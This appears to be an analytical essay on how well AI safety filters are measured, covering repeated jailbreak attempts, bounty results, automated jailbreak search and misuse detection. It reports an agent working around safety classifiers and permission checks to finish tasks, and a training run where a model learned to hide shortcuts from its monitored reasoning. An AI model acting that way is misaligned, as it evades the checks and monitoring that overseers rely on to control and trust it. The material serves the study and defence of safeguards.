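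Assuming that attempts are independent can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that half of all harmful requests pass 10 percent of the time and the other half never pass. The average miss rate is still 5 percent, but the average chance of success in ten tries is 33 percent instead of the 40 percent that independence would give. On the other hand, an attacker who learns from each block will do better than one who guesses.

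Blocks also give the developer information. An attacker needs 20 tries on average to get past a filter that catches 95 percent of them, and 19 of those tries leave a record. If the developer can tell that the tries come from one person and suspends that person after three blocks, the attacker's chance of success falls to 1 − 0.95^3, or 14 percent. With a false-reject rate of 0.5 percent, the rule would also suspend about 2 in 1,000 honest users who each make fifty requests. That figure assumes that false rejects are random, but they probably affect the same chemists and security researchers repeatedly.

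The generator itself can also try again, because an AI agent carrying out a long task can see that a filter has stopped a step and look for another way to finish. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in rare cases, with the aim of completing the user's task. Together with a few related cases, these made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Even so, a generator that reacts to blocks isn't fixed in the sense that the simple arithmetic requires, although its weights never change.

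### Ordinary and hostile tests of the same filter

In an early experiment, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared both kinds of performance in a filter for a story generator (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The generator added one sentence to a three-sentence excerpt, and the filter had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The team trained a first version on ordinary labelled examples, then added three rounds of examples that had fooled earlier versions, which gave four filters to compare.

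On ordinary data the four filters performed almost identically. People labelled 2,447 of 100,033 new snippets as injurious. One filter missed three of these and the others missed two each. The thresholds were very strict, so each filter also blocked about a quarter of the harmless snippets. Only about 9 percent of the snippets blocked by the final version were injurious.

Blocking continuations barely reduced quality, because the system drew another continuation after each block. Reviewers who compared filtered and unfiltered continuations preferred the filtered one about 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss of quality. Few deployed services have such an easy remedy, because a customer with one particular question can't switch to another when the filter blocks the first.

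Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to write an injurious snippet that the filter would accept. With a software tool to help them, they took 13 minutes on average for each success against the first version of the filter and 26 minutes against the last. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The ordinary test did not show this difference.

The results are encouraging for adversarial training but not for the robustness of the final filter. It let an injury through about once in 50,000 ordinary snippets, yet a contractor could produce a snippet that got past it in under an hour. The comparison is loose because contractors collecting training examples only had to bring the injury score below 5 percent, while the filters in the ordinary test used thresholds of about 0.2 percent. The snippets that got past later versions of the filter seemed milder, but one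 researcher rated only ten per filter, and members of the team wrote worse ones than the contractors had.

Random testing also limited how precisely Ziegler and colleagues could measure their filter's miss rate. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with true miss rates from about 0.01 to 0.3 percent. A developer would need far more than the 100,000 labelled snippets in this test to tell two very good filters apart on ordinary data.

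### Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic's filters. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a given field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check what users send and another to check what the model writes. Language models generated the training examples by following a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

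The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine reports reached that level of detail on more than six questions.

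The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. Sharma and colleagues then built a filter for chemical weapons content that used less compute and refused fewer requests, and tested it on stored attacks.

| Measure | Model alone | With the second system |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks refused | 14% | Over 95% |
| Ordinary conversations refused | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points more |
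| Computing cost of running the model | Baseline | 23.7% more |

The evidence that a filter withstands human attackers and the evidence that it adds few refusals therefore come from two different systems. Stored attacks can't adapt to a new filter, even if some are of kinds absent from its training data. The increase in refusals was measured on only 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and it was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

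The bounty also unintentionally tested a grader. An AI grader compared each answer with a list of expected points, and participants earned money if they scored high enough. They could also resubmit once after learning which answers had qualified. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited this grader rather than the filter, for example by writing very long answers that picked up points through volume. The number of successes therefore probably overstates how much useful information got past the filter.

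*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computing. It replaces the input classifier with one that reads the answer together with the request, and it divides the work into two stages. In the production version, a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, checks every exchange by reading internal activations that the guarded model has to compute anyway. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block. A false alarm from the probe alone only adds some computing, so the system can tolerate many of them.

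The table compares four versions. A high-risk find is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost | Attack attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
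| Request and answer read together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The savings are certain, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk finds on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The guarded models, the questions and the rewards also differed between some of the tests. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and the single high-risk find took 30 hours. Nobody in the bounty found an attack that got answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty found one for the two-stage version either, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

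Part of the improvement comes from combining graders that make different mistakes. On stored attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other, and pairing an external classifier with the probe worked better than pairing it with another external classifier. This is consistent with the arithmetic for averaging correlated graders. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights on the same data they used to report the result, which may slightly overstate it, but equal weights did nearly as well.

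An attack that gets past a filter may also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 32 and 49 percent under two attacks of the kinds that had got past the previous generation of filters. The large difference between those two scores suggests that someone could find attacks that reduce accuracy less, so a developer shouldn't rely on this effect for protection.

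### Filters on the models of 2026

Recent safety reports assess how well safeguards cover harmful requests separately from their adversarial robustness. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a part on each, and Anthropic's September system card makes the same division for cyberattacks. Fable 5.1's filters blocked fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

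Anthropic drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks with five levels, the highest of which is "critical". The level depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily others can discover it. Finding no critical jailbreaks does not rule out less severe ones. Such a scale suits filters better than a count of misses because one reusable attack may matter more than a thousand isolated errors.

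Independent tests show large differences between companies' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, measured what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but an attacker could break those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The cost of an attack is a useful measure for a filter because, unlike a catch rate, it reflects repeated tries.

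The effort needed to break a filter depends on the attackers' tools, which are improving. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that the system did better than the human participants in 23 of 24 tests and took no more than 48 hours. A filter that withstood 1,700 hours of human effort may therefore fail within two days of automated search. Hours of human testing are becoming a weaker measure of robustness, though developers can run such a search themselves before release and fix what it finds.

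### When the verdicts reach the generator

A developer can also put optimization pressure on its own filter. Suppose a company counts blocked outputs and keeps adjusting its model until the count falls. Before the changes, the filter blocks 950 bad outputs per million and misses 50. Afterwards it blocks 100 and misses 200. The company sees the 89 percent fall in blocks as an improvement, but its users receive four times as many bad outputs. The company has selected model versions by the filter's score without training on it, which is the leak that Gleave warned of in auditing tools.

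A filter's verdicts can also affect what goes into training data. Anthropic's system card lists classification among the methods the company used to clean and filter training data. Removing whatever a fixed filter blocks is fairly safe, but a developer who rewards the model for passing the filter is using it as a training grader.

Some uses fall between filtering and training or selection. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on a larger classifier's scores. This worked about as well as training on the original labels, but the probe could inherit the larger classifier's blind spots. They also suggest using classifier signals to influence which words the model chooses. The filter would then help select outputs as well as block them, so its record as a filter would no longer show whether it was robust enough.

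Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally used this reasoning as a training target, by letting a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to it. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

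The model was still taking shortcuts, although anyone who judged the run by the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of solutions that go with shortcuts became 26 percent more common during the run. If shortcuts themselves rose by the same amount, the unmentioned ones became about four times as common, rising from 11.2 to 45.9 (1.26 × 36.4).

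The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The reasoning is useful for monitoring partly because training has not taught the model what to leave out of it.

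### Misses that nobody counts

A developer can review every block, but a missed output looks like any other output that passed. In the example with a million outputs, the 50 misses are scattered among the 994,055 that users received. Someone would have to read about 60,000 of these for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Refusal rates from live traffic are therefore much easier to publish than miss rates. The production version of Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.05 percent of traffic, or 500 exchanges per million, so it had at most 500 false rejects per million. The refusal rate doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct or how many harmful exchanges went through.

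A stronger grader is the usual substitute for human readers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after its own response. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another grader, so misuse that neither flagged doesn't count as a miss. The method also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is good evidence that it helps.

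Two graders can be used to estimate how many bad outputs both have missed, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose each finds 80 bad outputs, people confirm them all, and 72 are on both lists. Each grader has found 90 percent of what the other found, which suggests a total of 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89. Together they have found 88, so only one seems to be missing. If another 60 bad outputs get past both graders, the estimate is still 89, although each grader has caught only 54 percent of the bad outputs.

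Harm discovered later provides another check on safeguards, though an incomplete one. Zhang and colleagues mention a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to attempt intrusions into about thirty organisations. Such cases prove that safeguards miss some attacks, but we can't calculate a miss rate from them because nobody knows how many similar attempts the safeguards stopped or how many remain undiscovered.

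False rejects can also go uncounted if users never learn of them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's description of a measure that, without telling the user, makes Fable 5 less effective at developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. A silent safeguard gives an attacker less feedback than a visible block, but an honest user who gets a worse answer has no reason to report a mistake.

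Outsiders usually have even less information than developers. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) called OpenAI's decision to publish its evaluation of the child-safety classifier a rare move in a field where platforms had relied on a few opaque classifiers. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's safety is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

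A catch rate also covers only the traffic that a filter sees. If the base rate of bad outputs is the same, a million unfiltered exchanges let through as many bad outputs as 20 million exchanges behind a filter that catches 95 percent of them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, though the contractors may well have asked for nothing dangerous.
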